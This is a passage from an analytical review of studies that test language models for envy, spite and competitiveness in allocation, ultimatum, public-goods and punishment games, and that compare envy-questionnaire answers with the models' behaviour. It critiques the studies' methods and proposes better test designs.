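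In table 1, Qwen-3-30B switched from A to C after an aggressive move by its opponent, giving up four points. The researchers call this both envious and spiteful, but neither label quite explains it. An envious model could have escaped last place by choosing B, which gives up only one point, and C gives no larger lead. Retaliation fits better, because the switch came right after a hostile move. So does the possibility that the model chose C for how much it would hurt the rival, without going back to check B. GPT-5-Mini behaved similarly in table 1, moving from B to C when behind and back to B once the gap had narrowed, although staying on B would have narrowed the gap just as fast.

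### What the choices do support

The best-supported finding is that several models repeatedly gave up a point to finish ahead of a rival instead of behind it. If Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B as uniformly as Ramamoorthy and colleagues say, either a γ between 0.25 and 2 or envy with no wish to lead describes them well.

GPT-5-Mini's written reasons help a little in interpreting its choices. In explaining a choice of B in table 1, it wrote that A would leave it worse off relative to its rival, and that C and D offered the same advantage as B for fewer points. It described the payoffs correctly and gave the comparison with its rival as a reason to forgo a point. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, but here they are consistent with both the payoffs and the choice.

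The models also differ from one another. Grok-3-Mini's steady A and Claude-3.7-Sonnet's steady B in table 3 can't both come from one shared disposition to chase status. It also seems safe to say that some models pick harmful options more often when told they are behind. How often is unclear from the heat maps, because different mixes of choices can produce the same average. A score of 0.5 for points given up in table 1 could come from a model that always chose C or from one that split its choices evenly between A and D, which are very different ways to play. The percentage of first-turn choices that went to each option, before any status cue, would be more informative than all three scores.

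The evidence doesn't show any model giving up points to widen a lead it already has. Llama-4-Maverick is the one possible exception, because it chose C and D in table 2. But it also chose D in table 3, where that choice shrinks its lead, so it is hard to believe that it made the table 2 choices to widen its lead.

### From a workplace simulation to four questionnaires

The study has more than one version, and the versions differ on which models are envious. The earlier text pairs the point game with a workplace simulation in which the models respond to seven scenarios, such as unequal pay and an offer of leadership. Llama-4-Maverick, the most destructive player in the point game, is the most collaborative in the simulation, with a collaboration score of 0.411 and an empathy score of 0.469. Claude-3.7-Sonnet and Grok-3-Mini have the higher envy scores, at 0.714 and 0.710, although Grok-3-Mini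 was the model without envy in the point game. According to the abstract of the later version, some models sacrifice points to reduce a rival's advantage and others maximise their own points, but the abstract doesn't name the models in either group.

The simulation's prompt asked each model to be "authentic, not corporate" about life in a competitive workplace, and included all earlier scenarios. Ramamoorthy and colleagues conclude that models can learn from such experiences and mature, because envy fell between the first scenario and the leadership offer in 95.3 percent of "models". That percentage is impossible with eight models, but it matches 61 of the 64 pairings. A simpler explanation for the drop is that the leadership offer, the last scenario, was good news, and the models wrote what a person would write on receiving it.

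In place of the simulation, the later version uses four psychological questionnaires.

The first is the Benign and Malicious Envy Scale, or BeMaS. *The Dispositional Benign and Malicious Envy Scale (BeMaS) & Translations* (Lange and Crusius, 2015) distinguishes benign envy, which drives people to catch up, from malicious envy, which makes them want to pull the other person down. Five items measure each kind, on a scale from 1 to 6. All the models averaged above 4.0 for benign envy and between about 3.2 and 4.6 for malicious envy. People scored lower in two other papers, particularly for malicious envy. In *Your Co-author Received 150 Citations*, which used two items for each kind, respondents averaged 3.68 for benign envy and 2.34 for malicious envy. In *The Development and Validation of Measurement Scales of Upward State Social Comparison*, which adapted the scale to social media use, the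 averages were 3.59 and 2.25. If the models' ratings are on the original six-point scale, even the lowest model average for malicious envy was nearly a point above the averages for people in these papers.

The wording of the items may explain these scores, which taken literally would make the models considerably more resentful than people. One malicious item, "I feel ill will towards people I envy", presupposes that the respondent envies someone, so a respondent who envies nobody has no good way to answer it. Agreeing with any item also raises the score, so a respondent that tends to agree with whatever it reads will score high on both the benign and malicious halves. Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-5-Mini seem to have responded this way, since they rated benign and malicious items almost the same. Grok-3-Mini's ratings of malicious items clustered at 1 and 4, as if it sometimes accepted the premise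 and sometimes didn't.

The second questionnaire comes from Rentzsch and Gross (2015), *Domain-Specific Envy Scale*, and has 15 items about attractiveness, competence and wealth, each rated from 1 to 7. All 15 express distress (it bothers me, it is hard to bear, it eats me up inside), and none is reverse-worded. Ramamoorthy and colleagues replaced "others" with a named rival model, so Grok-3-Mini had to rate how much it was eaten up inside when Claude-Haiku came across better to its users. (Claude-Haiku replaces Claude-3.7-Sonnet in this part of the study.) Each model then wrote a short reflection.

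The reflections are dramatic. Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote of "the audacity of a lesser model" and proposed to look for weaknesses to exploit. Grok-3-Mini wrote that it was frustrated "to no end". Mistral-Small's ratings ranged from 4.73 to 6.36, all above the midpoint of 4, while Claude-Haiku gave the lowest ratings and used the most detached language. But an item of this kind reads like the opening line of a jealous character's monologue, and a request for a reflection asks the model to continue it, which language models are very good at doing convincingly. The results may reflect how readily each model plays the part more than what it would do with points at stake.

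The third questionnaire, the WEAS, measures envy at work and splits reactions into challenge (wanting to improve) and threat (the more hostile kind). The researchers correlated each model's pattern of answers with the human factor loadings, which measure how closely each item is tied to challenge or threat among people. For challenge, the correlations ranged from −0.66 to −0.92, with a mean of −0.80. For threat, they ranged from +0.02 for Gemini-2.0-Flash to −0.68 for Llama-4-Maverick, with a mean of −0.31. The researchers didn't report how strongly the models agreed with the items.

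Ramamoorthy and colleagues interpret a correlation of −0.68 as the strongest alignment with human sensitivity to threat, but a negative correlation means the reverse, as they state in a note to their own results. The comparison is unreliable even without the sign error. A loading measures how well an item distinguishes people with more of a trait from people with less, not how much people agree with the item. A model could therefore answer exactly like an average person and its answers could still have a zero or negative correlation with the loadings.

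The last questionnaire, SIDE, treats two models as siblings and asks, for example, which is more understanding or starts more fights, on a scale from −2 to +2. Most models rated themselves above their sibling. Grok-3-Mini did so most strongly, and the researchers describe it, DeepSeek and Qwen-3-30B as having narcissistic profiles. Gemini-2.0-Flash was the most modest of the eight, which is surprising because it had just expressed rage at a lesser rival. The models have to invent their answers because they have no sibling whose behaviour they can remember, and a high opinion of oneself is different from envy.

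Set side by side, the results from the different parts of the study do not describe stable characters.

| Model | Point game | Workplace simulation | Domain-specific envy | Sibling comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | most destructive | most collaborative | moderate | rates itself above its sibling |
| Grok-3-Mini | no envy | among the most envious | mixed | highest opinion of itself |
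| Gemini-2.0-Flash | adapts to the situation | not singled out | malicious | most modest |

This roughly fits other work on models' self-descriptions. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits that vary between language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and compared the answers with human ratings of what the same models wrote. The average correlation was 0.09. Only wordiness had a much higher correlation, at 0.40, and even that was uncertain. The questionnaire still gave highly consistent scores every time, so a model could answer questions about envy consistently without those answers matching its behavior. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) similarly found that results from questionnaires written for people agreed poorly with the values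 the models expressed in realistic replies to users.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that self-reports can predict behaviour better under narrow conditions. They asked 11 models about their intentions in a particular task, then gave them the task in the same conversation. Excluding a test of implicit bias, the correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40, about the same as in people, while broad personality questions did not predict behaviour. The 11 included two models from the point game. The overall correlation was +0.50 for Llama-4-Maverick and −0.53 for Claude-3.7-Sonnet, so the more Claude professed an attitude, the less it tended to act on it.

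None of these three studies used an envy scale, and some envy scale might predict allocations. A tester could find out by asking a model to rate its agreement with statements about how it intends to divide points in the game it is about to play, with half worded so that agreement means indifference to the rival, and then comparing its ratings with its allocation. If the questions and the game share a conversation, though, the questions may change the allocation. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it, so the tester would also need runs in which the model plays without answering the questions first.

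## Ultimatum games: what offers and rejections show

In *neuralFOMO*, some models gave up a point to finish ahead, but this may only reflect a preference against finishing behind. Rejections in the ultimatum game are ambiguous in the same way. A responder that rejects a low offer loses some money and causes the proposer to lose more. This could reflect rivalry, but it could also reflect a preference against finishing behind, because the rejection leaves the two players level.

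### The rejection threshold

Let the sum be 1, and let the proposer offer a share x of no more than half. If the responder accepts, it gets x, the proposer gets 1 − x, and the responder is behind by 1 − 2x. If it rejects, both get nothing and its utility is zero. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, the responder accepts when

x − α(1 − 2x) ≥ 0, which means x ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

Under the gap function, accepting is worth x − γ(1 − 2x), so the responder accepts when x is at least γ/(1 + 2γ), the same formula as before with γ in place of α. A spiteful responder's threshold is s/(1 + s), which equals γ/(1 + 2γ) once s is converted to γ. A model that rejects every offer below 25 percent and accepts the rest could therefore have an α of 0.5, a γ of 0.5 or an s of 0.33, because its responses to offers between zero and half would be the same in all three cases.

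The table applies the formula to the four values of α that Fehr and Schmidt assign to people.

| α or γ | Lowest acceptable share | Share of people with this α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any offer | 30 percent |
| 0.5 | 25 percent | 30 percent |
| 1 | 33 percent | 30 percent |
| 4 | 44 percent | 10 percent |

The threshold rises towards half but never reaches it, so neither envy nor competitiveness can explain a responder that rejects an even split. A tester can convert a threshold x back to a parameter by computing x/(1 − 2x), which climbs steeply near half. A lowest acceptable share of 40 percent gives 2, 45 percent gives 4.5 and 49 percent gives 24.5. A few high thresholds can therefore dominate an average α, so reporting the thresholds themselves is safer.

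Accepting a low offer is more informative than rejecting one. A responder that accepts 1 percent of the sum can't have an α or a γ much above 0.01, at least in that game, so its choice is evidence against both envy and competitiveness.

*A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2010) has the best human figures for comparison. Its 61 subjects said whether they would accept each of the 21 possible whole-pound offers out of £20, knowing that one of their decisions might count for real money. The lowest offer they would accept was £4 or less for about 31 percent of them, £5 or £6 for 33 percent, £7 to £9 for 23 percent, and £10 for 13 percent. So about 69 percent would have rejected an offer of 20 percent, and 36 percent an offer of 30 percent. The values in the table predict rejection rates of 70 and 40 percent.

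### Changing the game to separate the motives

An experiment can include offers above half, which put the responder ahead. A competitive responder accepts all of them. An inequality-averse responder rejects an offer of share x only if β is greater than x/(2x − 1), which is 3 for an offer of 60 percent and 1.33 for an offer of 80 percent. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1, so their model also predicts acceptance. Accepting a very generous offer therefore reveals little about which preference the responder has, but rejecting one is good evidence against competitiveness. In the experiment by Blanco and colleagues, seven of the 61 subjects did reject every offer above some point higher than half. They could be almost sure that no such offer would come, so they risked almost no money by rejecting them.

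A tester can also have a random device choose the split. The proposer has then done nothing that deserves punishment, so a responder that rejects low offers only to punish greed should accept them. An envious or competitive responder should reject the same offers as before, because α and γ apply to payoffs regardless of who chose them. Retaliation therefore can't explain rejections of a random split, but either envy or competitiveness still could.

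To do that, the tester has to let a responder who is already ahead cut the proposer's payoff. Suppose a random device offers the responder 6 points out of 10, and rejecting gives the responder 5 and the proposer 1 instead of leaving both with nothing. The responder then faces the earlier allocation choice between (6, 4) and (5, 1), and rejects only with a γ above 0.5 or an equivalent spite weight. None of the language-model studies below gave responders this choice.

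### Two attempts to measure envy and guilt

Ross and colleagues had language models play both roles, mostly with pools of $2 to $10 and offers in whole dollars, and repeated each question 100 times. Six of their nine models passed the arithmetic test for this game: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 13B. All six are now old. They concluded that the models' choices generally showed less envy and more guilt than people's.

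The envy result is reasonable. Each model's α comes from the smallest offer it accepted more than half the time, converted with the formula above. Most models accepted lower offers than people tend to. The exception was Llama 2 13B, which rejected every offer and so received a very large α. But no value of α describes that behavior, because even the most envious responder would accept an even split.

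The guilt result has a more serious problem because its measure, β, is higher for less generous proposers. Ross and colleagues set β equal to 1 minus the average share offered, so a proposer that offers nothing gets the maximum of 1, and one that gives everything away gets 0. GPT-4 offered 46 percent on average, for a β of 0.54, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most generous of the six models, offered 62 percent, for a β of 0.38. Human proposers in the experiment by Blanco and colleagues offered 40 percent on average, so the same formula would give them a β of 0.6, higher than that of any of the models. Ross and colleagues instead compared the models with Fehr and Schmidt's human values, which average about 0.32 but were calculated differently. The models' average offers, which ranged from 46 to 62 percent, do show that they offered more than people usually do.

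The formula seems to come from a different game. Blanco and colleagues estimated β by asking dictators to choose between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other player, and a smaller amount paid equally to both. A dictator who is indifferent between keeping £20 and each player getting £4 would give up £16 for equality, and has a β of 1 − 4/20, or 0.8. Ross and colleagues replaced the equal payment with the ultimatum offer, so a proposer who offers little gets a high β.

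Blanco and colleagues avoided using ultimatum offers to measure guilt (β). An offer depends on what the proposer expects the responder to accept, and if a few responders are demanding, offering half can be the most profitable choice even for a selfish proposer. Offers also narrow β only to broad ranges. In the study's data, offers revealed little about guilt. Of the 33 subjects with a β above 0.5, 18 offered exactly half, as did 11 of the 26 with a lower β, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A dictator game removes the first two problems, and Federal Reserve economists have since used dictator games to study language models' preferences.

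In Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Google's Gemma-7B played nearly the same game, again with pools of $2 to $10 and whole-dollar offers. The paper reports an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542. It also says that Gemma accepts any positive offer, which contradicts the reported α. A responder with an α of 0.454 would reject offers below 0.454/1.908, or about 24 percent of the pool, so it would turn down both $1 and $2 out of $10. A responder that accepts $1 out of $10 has an α of at most 0.125.

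The whole-dollar offers probably explain much of the mismatch. One dollar is 10 percent of the largest pool and 50 percent of the smallest. If a model accepts $1 from every pool, the formula gives an α of 0.125 for the $10 pool, 0.5 for the $4 pool and 1 for the $3 pool, although the model has never refused any money. The formula divides by zero for the $2 pool, and the average for pools of $3 to $10 is 0.34. The remaining difference could come from Gemma sometimes refusing $1, since the average threshold was about $1.50 in versions of the game with male and female players. An α of 0.45 in this design may therefore reflect the size of the smallest possible offer more than envy.

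The reported β is what the formula used by Ross and colleagues gives for an average offer of about 46 percent, and Gemma's offers averaged between 46 and 48 percent in the versions with male and female players. Corazzini and colleagues concluded that Gemma reverses the human pattern, because its β is larger than its α. Neither number is reliable enough to support that comparison, and Blanco and colleagues found a β larger than α in 23 of their 61 subjects, so the pattern isn't unusual in people.

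### What models will accept

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models for the smallest amount they would accept out of $100. GPT-4o answered $1 in all 100 runs, which puts both its α and its γ at or below about 0.01. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also accepted less than people did. Only DeepSeek-V3's threshold wasn't reliably below the human one. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the models that most often chose to finish ahead in the point game, and either envy or competitiveness could explain both results.

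GPT-4o also gave away exactly $50 in every dictator game, which neither a greedy nor a competitive player would do. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, its choices in the two games fit a player with almost no envy and a β of at least 0.5. It may instead have given the standard answers to two famous questions, which are to share equally as a dictator and accept anything as a responder. The format of the question also matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced open answers with a list of options, 55 percent of their comparisons across models and roles changed significantly.

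*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) gives the most detailed results on both roles. Araujo and Uhlig tested six models with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. They varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the opponent was a person or another AI, and repeated each combination 50 times. The last column below converts each model's average lowest acceptable share into the α or γ that would produce it.

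| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Implied α or γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 percent | 11.8 percent | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 percent | 16.5 percent | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 percent | 10.0 percent | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 percent | 46.7 percent | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 percent | 36.3 percent | 1.3 |

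Four of the six models are less demanding than the typical person, whose α is about 0.5. The two demanding models are the smallest, but size can't be the whole explanation because the small models in Wang and colleagues' study accepted low offers. Llama 3.2 3B insisted on at least half in most situations but accepted much less when it played for itself against another AI, so no single α or γ describes it.

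GPT-5 mini's ultimatum game result conflicts with its behavior in the point game. Its choice of 4 and 2 over 5 and 7 there implied either a γ above 0.25, which would lead a responder to reject offers below about 17 percent, or an α above 0.5, which would lead it to reject offers below about 25 percent. But its stated choice in the ultimatum game was to accept a fraction of one percent. The competitive wording of the point game may have led it to give weight to the rival's payoff, or the ultimatum game may have prompted a textbook solution. Either way, an estimate from one game doesn't predict what the model does in the other.

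*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of studies comparing models with people, also found that models reject fewer unfair offers than people, who often reject offers below about 30 percent. Models made more equal offers as well. According to Teo, models retrieve the standard solution to a well-known game from their training data and don't reproduce the ways people depart from it. This is consistent with GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini accepting offers of almost nothing, but not with the generous offers, because the standard solution is for the proposer to offer as little as possible.

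Familiarity with the original experiments can also produce human-like rejections. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models rejected more low offers when the prompt put them in a sad or disgusted mood, as people did in those experiments. The researchers suggest that the models may match people because their training data often describe the experiments. An α measured under a single prompt may therefore reflect a mood or a remembered result.

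### Why an offer is hard to interpret

A proposer's best offer depends on what it wants and on what it thinks the responder will accept. In the experiment by Blanco and colleagues, an even split would have earned a proposer £10 for certain. About 64 percent of responders would have accepted £6, leaving the proposer with £14, so that offer was worth about £9 on average. Because of the risk of rejection, a proposer that wanted only money would have done best to offer half, and its offer would have looked fair.

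But an offer of £6 also gave the proposer an average lead of about £5. A proposer with a γ above about 0.2 would prefer it to an equal split, even if it knew how often responders would refuse. So would a greedy proposer that overestimated the chance of acceptance, or one that enjoyed taking risks. We can't tell from the offer alone which explanation is correct.

Comparing ultimatum offers with dictator allocations helps to isolate the part of an offer that responds to the risk of rejection. Whatever a proposer wants, giving the other player the power to reject should make it offer at least as much. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested this on ten models with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees, asking each model 150 times in each condition. Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game than they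 gave as dictators. (One column heading in their summary table reverses this comparison.)

| Model | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more than as dictator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45 percent | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 percent | yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 percent | yes, except at the largest sum |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20 percent | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 percent | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 percent | no |
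| GPT-4o | 34 percent | no |
| GPT-4 | 23 percent | no |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6 percent | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 percent | no |

Polachek and colleagues took their instructions from an earlier experiment in Northeast India. The instructions were meant to produce low offers, and because of this people offered 19 percent on average, about half the usual 40 percent. The instructions state that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer should offer the minimum. A model that follows this advice will make a low offer whatever its preferences. The prompt also asked the models to answer as if they were human, so the results partly reflect each model's prediction of what a person would do.

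DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest example of a strategic proposer. As a dictator it almost always gave nothing. Its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, although it often offered more, and in its written reasoning it weighed how little it could offer without being refused. A greedy proposer and a competitive proposer would both behave this way. The five models that gave more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game are harder to explain, because no stable preference would make the threat of rejection reduce an offer. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to recognize the difference between the two games.

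Another of their results counts against guilt as a general explanation for the generous offers. In half of the trials, the prompt told the model that it already had 493 rupees. A model that counted that money and disliked being ahead should have offered more, but nine of the ten models offered less, although for three of them the effect was very small. This evidence is weak because the prompt didn't say what the responder already had.

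### Offers above half

Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' behavior into three patterns. In "Spock mode", the model offers the minimum and accepts almost anything. In "human mode", it offers a near-equal split and rejects low offers. In "altruistic mode", it gives away much more than half. The same model can switch between modes when the sum or the players change.

Offers above half look like the opposite of a positional preference because the proposer chooses to end up behind. They are rare among people, and only two of the 61 subjects in the experiment by Blanco and colleagues made one. Yet the models' written explanations mostly concern the risk of rejection rather than the other player's welfare. In one of them, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9, reasoning that this made the person more likely to get something. This reasoning is mistaken because any responder with a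 fixed α or γ already accepts half, so offering more does not make acceptance more likely. Mistral's own average threshold was also below half. Some explanations also called the game zero-sum, although a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Araujo and Uhlig do not describe a wish to finish ahead among the recurring themes.

Some of the largest offers may come from the answer format. The prompt gave the model "$10 to distribute" between the two players, and the answer form asked for an amount to keep and an amount to distribute. A model that read this literally would enter $0 to keep and $10 to distribute. Araujo and Uhlig discarded answers that didn't add up to the total, but this answer does add up, so they wouldn't have discarded it.

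### Human and AI opponents

Four of the six models offered more to a person than to another AI. The average increase was 27 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 13 for Llama 3.2 3B, and 7 each for GPT-5 mini and Mistral. Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear difference, and Gemma offered people 24 points less.

Even a proposer that cares only about money should offer more to a person than to an AI, because people reject low offers and most of these models do so less often. The four models' offers therefore don't show that they were more competitive towards other AIs. The models' rejection thresholds also fit poorly with their own offers. When DeepSeek-R1 advised a person playing against an AI, it recommended offering about 10 percent. When it was the AI responding to a person, its threshold was about 27 percent for $10 and 13 percent for $10,000, and it would have rejected its own recommended offer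 at every sum.

Araujo and Uhlig also calculated how much of the best possible payoff each proposer lost. They assumed that people accept offers of at least 25 percent and that an AI opponent has the same threshold as the model making the offer. When GPT-5 mini played for itself, it lost about 8 percent against another AI and 60 percent against a person. They attribute the larger losses against people partly to training that makes models too accommodating. Generosity can't be the main reason for GPT-5 mini, because its offers to people averaged only about 17 or 18 percent. Most of its loss must come from offers below 25 percent, which count as rejected.

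Four of the six models also offered more when they played for themselves than when they advised a person. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92 percent of $10 when playing for itself and about 20 percent when advising a person. If these models preferred to finish ahead of their opponents, they should have offered less when playing for themselves.

As in allocation choices, the size of the sum shouldn't matter under either utility function. But four models offered a smaller share as the sum grew, with the share falling 5 to 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase. People also tend to offer smaller shares and reject less often when the stakes are high. An α or γ estimated with $10 may therefore not hold for $10,000, for either models or people.

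A tester studying a proposer's preferences can state the acceptance rates in the prompt so that the proposer doesn't have to guess them. For example, the tester could state that the responder always accepts 10 points out of 20 and accepts 6 points 64 percent of the time. A proposer that wants only points should then offer 10, and one with a γ above 0.2 should offer 6. Because a risk-seeking proposer would also offer 6, the tester should also present the same gamble without a second player, as a choice between 10 points for certain and a 64 percent chance of 14.

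## Public-goods and punishment games: free-riding, spite and norm enforcement

A free rider in a public-goods game finishes ahead of everyone who contributed and usually also maximizes its own points. Like keeping everything in the dictator game, free-riding therefore doesn't show whether a player wants to beat the others or to earn as much as possible.

Let m be the number of points each player receives for every point in the pool. A player who contributes one point changes its own payoff by m − 1 and raises every other player's payoff by m. The contributor's payoff minus that of each other player therefore falls by 1, whatever the value of m. If the gap function uses the other players' average payoff in place of the rival's, contributing one point changes the player's utility by m − 1 − γ.

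In an ordinary public-goods game, m is below 1, and a player with zero or positive γ contributes nothing. Low contributions therefore don't show whether a player cares about rank, which also limits what can be learned from a utility function fitted to such play. High contributions are more informative. At m = 0.5, a player described by the gap function contributes only if γ is below −0.5. An inequality-averse player with β above 0.5 would also contribute if it expected the others to do so.

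When m is above 1, a player earns more by contributing. Each point it withholds lowers its payoff by m − 1 points but raises that payoff relative to every other player's by one point, so it withholds only if γ is above m − 1. The table shows this for four players with 10 points each.

| Return m | All four contribute 10 | One player keeps its 10 | What that player gains | Its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
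| 0.5 | 20 each | 25, the others 15 | 5 points | 10 |
| 1.2 | 48 each | 46, the others 36 | loses 2 points | 10 |

At m = 1.2, the free rider gives up 2 points for a 10-point lead, which is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.2. The threshold rises to 0.5 at m = 1.5 and to 1 at m = 2.

Envy can still interfere, because a player that expects the others to keep their points would fall behind by contributing, and an envious player with α above m − 1 would rather withhold. The tester can prevent this by telling the player that everyone else has already contributed everything. Withholding then puts the player ahead, so neither envy nor inequality aversion gives it a reason to withhold. A player that only wants to finish first would withhold a single point, while a gap-seeking player would withhold all 10, since each withheld point widens its lead by the same amount.

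### Spite among students in Japan and China

Saijo and Nakamura ran this kind of test on people in *The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments* (1995). Groups of seven Japanese students played ten rounds at m = 0.7 and ten at m = 1/0.7 (about 1.43), with 10 units to invest in each round. In *The Spite Dilemma Revisited* (2007), Saijo, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment in Shanghai and compared 56 students from each country.

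At the higher return, a student whose six partners invested everything would earn 1,200 payoff units by also investing everything. By investing nothing, the student would earn 1,149 and finish 120 ahead of each partner. Investing nothing is worthwhile if γ is above 0.43. The table shows the average share of their units that students withheld at this return.

| Students | Played the high return second | Played the high return first |
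|---|---|---|
| Japan | 25 percent | 42 percent |
| China | 10 percent | 26 percent |

Saijo and Nakamura concluded that many of their subjects put their ranking ahead of their total payoff. They pointed out that when the return was high and full investment was the best strategy, students fell short of it by at least as much as they exceeded zero when the return was low and free-riding was best. A difference in the size of the losses weakens this evidence. Withholding a unit at the high return reduced a player's payoff by about 5 units, while investing one at the low return reduced it by 9. Careless players should therefore stray further from the best strategy at the high return, even if they don't care about rank. Students who had already played ten rounds also withheld much less, as one would expect if some of the withholding came from inexperience.

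The individual choices that Saijo and colleagues published suggest the same. A consistent gap-seeker would invest nothing in all ten high-return rounds, and no Japanese student did this. Nine of them invested everything every time, compared with 22 of the Chinese students, and most of the rest raised and lowered their investments between rounds. The student who came closest to steady gap-seeking was Chinese, and invested one unit in every high-return round. But confusion can't explain everything, because in a questionnaire afterwards, more than half of the Chinese students showed that they had noticed they could beat the others by investing less, and said they had preferred to earn more.

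Replications have been mixed. A Canadian experiment with the same design, which Saijo and colleagues cite, found no spite. *How Universal is Behavior?* (Brandts, Saijo and Schram, 2004) used a different design in Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States, and found only minor differences between the countries. Some people seem to give up money to finish ahead in these games, but how many do so depends heavily on the experiment.

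A player may also withhold contributions to punish a partner who refused to contribute. In *Non-excludable Public Goods Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2004) let each of two players commit to contributing nothing before the other decided how much to contribute. Free-riding became less common over time, which they attribute to spite among the subjects rather than kindness. Because withholding may be punishment, it is good evidence of rivalry only when the partner contributes.

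### Running the test on a language model

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested language models in a public-goods game where each player earns more by contributing. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how social norms emerge among model agents, varied the return a player gets on each unit it contributes, but used only 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), which puts models in games with a moral side, defines its public-goods game so that this return is always below 1. Free-riding in these studies can't reveal a positional preference, because a player that cared only about its own absolute payoff would also free-ride.

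Changing m in an existing prompt would be easy, but the new game would need two controls. Nearly everything written about public-goods games assumes that free-riding earns more than contributing, so a model may recognise the game and withhold out of habit. A comprehension check would catch some of these errors. The second control would be a version without other players, in which each invested point returns 1.2 points to the model. A model that withholds in both versions isn't trying to get ahead of anyone. If it invests everything when alone and nothing when its contribution would also help three others, rivalry is a plausible explanation.

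### Who gets punished, and at what price

In many public-goods experiments, players can give up points to reduce each other's payoffs after seeing who contributed. The thresholds are the same as in allocation choices. A gap-seeking player gives up 1 point to remove 3 if its γ is above 0.5, and never gives up 1 to remove 1. Someone who wants to enforce a norm may accept either trade, because the offender loses points in both.

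Who is punished matters as much as what punishment costs. Everyone receives the same amount from the pool, so free riders end up with more than generous contributors. Punishing a free rider could reflect envy, competitiveness or a sense of fairness. The table assumes that the punisher compares itself only with the target, and that its contribution lies between the free rider's and the generous contributor's.

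| What the punisher cares about | Free rider, 1 removes 3 | Free rider, 1 removes 1 | Contributor, 1 removes 3 | Contributor, 1 removes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payoff gap | pays if γ > 0.5 | never pays | pays if γ > 0.5 | never pays |
| Not being behind | pays if α > 0.5 | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| The target having less | pays if s > 0.33 | pays if s > 1 | pays if s > 0.33 | pays if s > 1 |
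| The norm | pays | may pay | never pays | never pays |

A tester therefore needs to let the model punish both free riders and contributors, at one price where punishing improves the model's payoff relative to the target's and at another where it does not. The model is enforcing a norm if it punishes only free riders and does so at both prices, whereas it is seeking a lead if it punishes both kinds of player but only at the price that improves its relative payoff.

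Group size also affects whether punishment improves the punisher's relative payoff. In a group of four, giving up 1 point to take 3 from another player lowers the average of the other three by 1, so a player that compares itself with that average gains nothing at any γ. In a group of seven, the same punishment leaves the punisher half a point worse off relative to the others' average. Two-player games avoid this problem because the target loses 3 points and the punisher loses only 1.

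### Are reasoning models greedy or competitive?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado compared each company's models that answer directly with its models that reason at length first. In their public-goods game, each of four players either kept 100 points or contributed them to a pool that was doubled and shared, so m was 0.5. They also ran the second-party punishment game described earlier, where the model could pay 6 points to remove 30 from an ungenerous partner, and a third-party version where the target had taken points from somebody else. The table shows how often, in 100 runs, each model contributed or punished.

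| Model | Contributed | Punished for itself | Punished for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking (reasoning) | 2 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 79 | 100 |

Claude-3.7-Sonnet changed much less, contributing 99 times without extended thinking and 93 times with it.

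Li and Shirado borrow the phrase "calculated greed" from a study of people, in which those who decided faster contributed more. They also suggest that reasoning models may have inherited a zero-sum mindset, because some of the techniques behind them came from programs built to win at poker. In the punishment games, greed and a zero-sum mindset both predict free-riding, but different uses of punishment. A greedy player never gives up points to punish, while a player that treats every loss to its rival as its own gain readily gives up 6 points to remove 30, which is worthwhile for any γ above 0.25.

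The results for o1 contradict the zero-sum explanation. It contributed in only 20 runs, but it punished the partner that had let it down in only 4, despite being 150 points behind that partner. This suggests that o1 gave little or no weight to its relative position.

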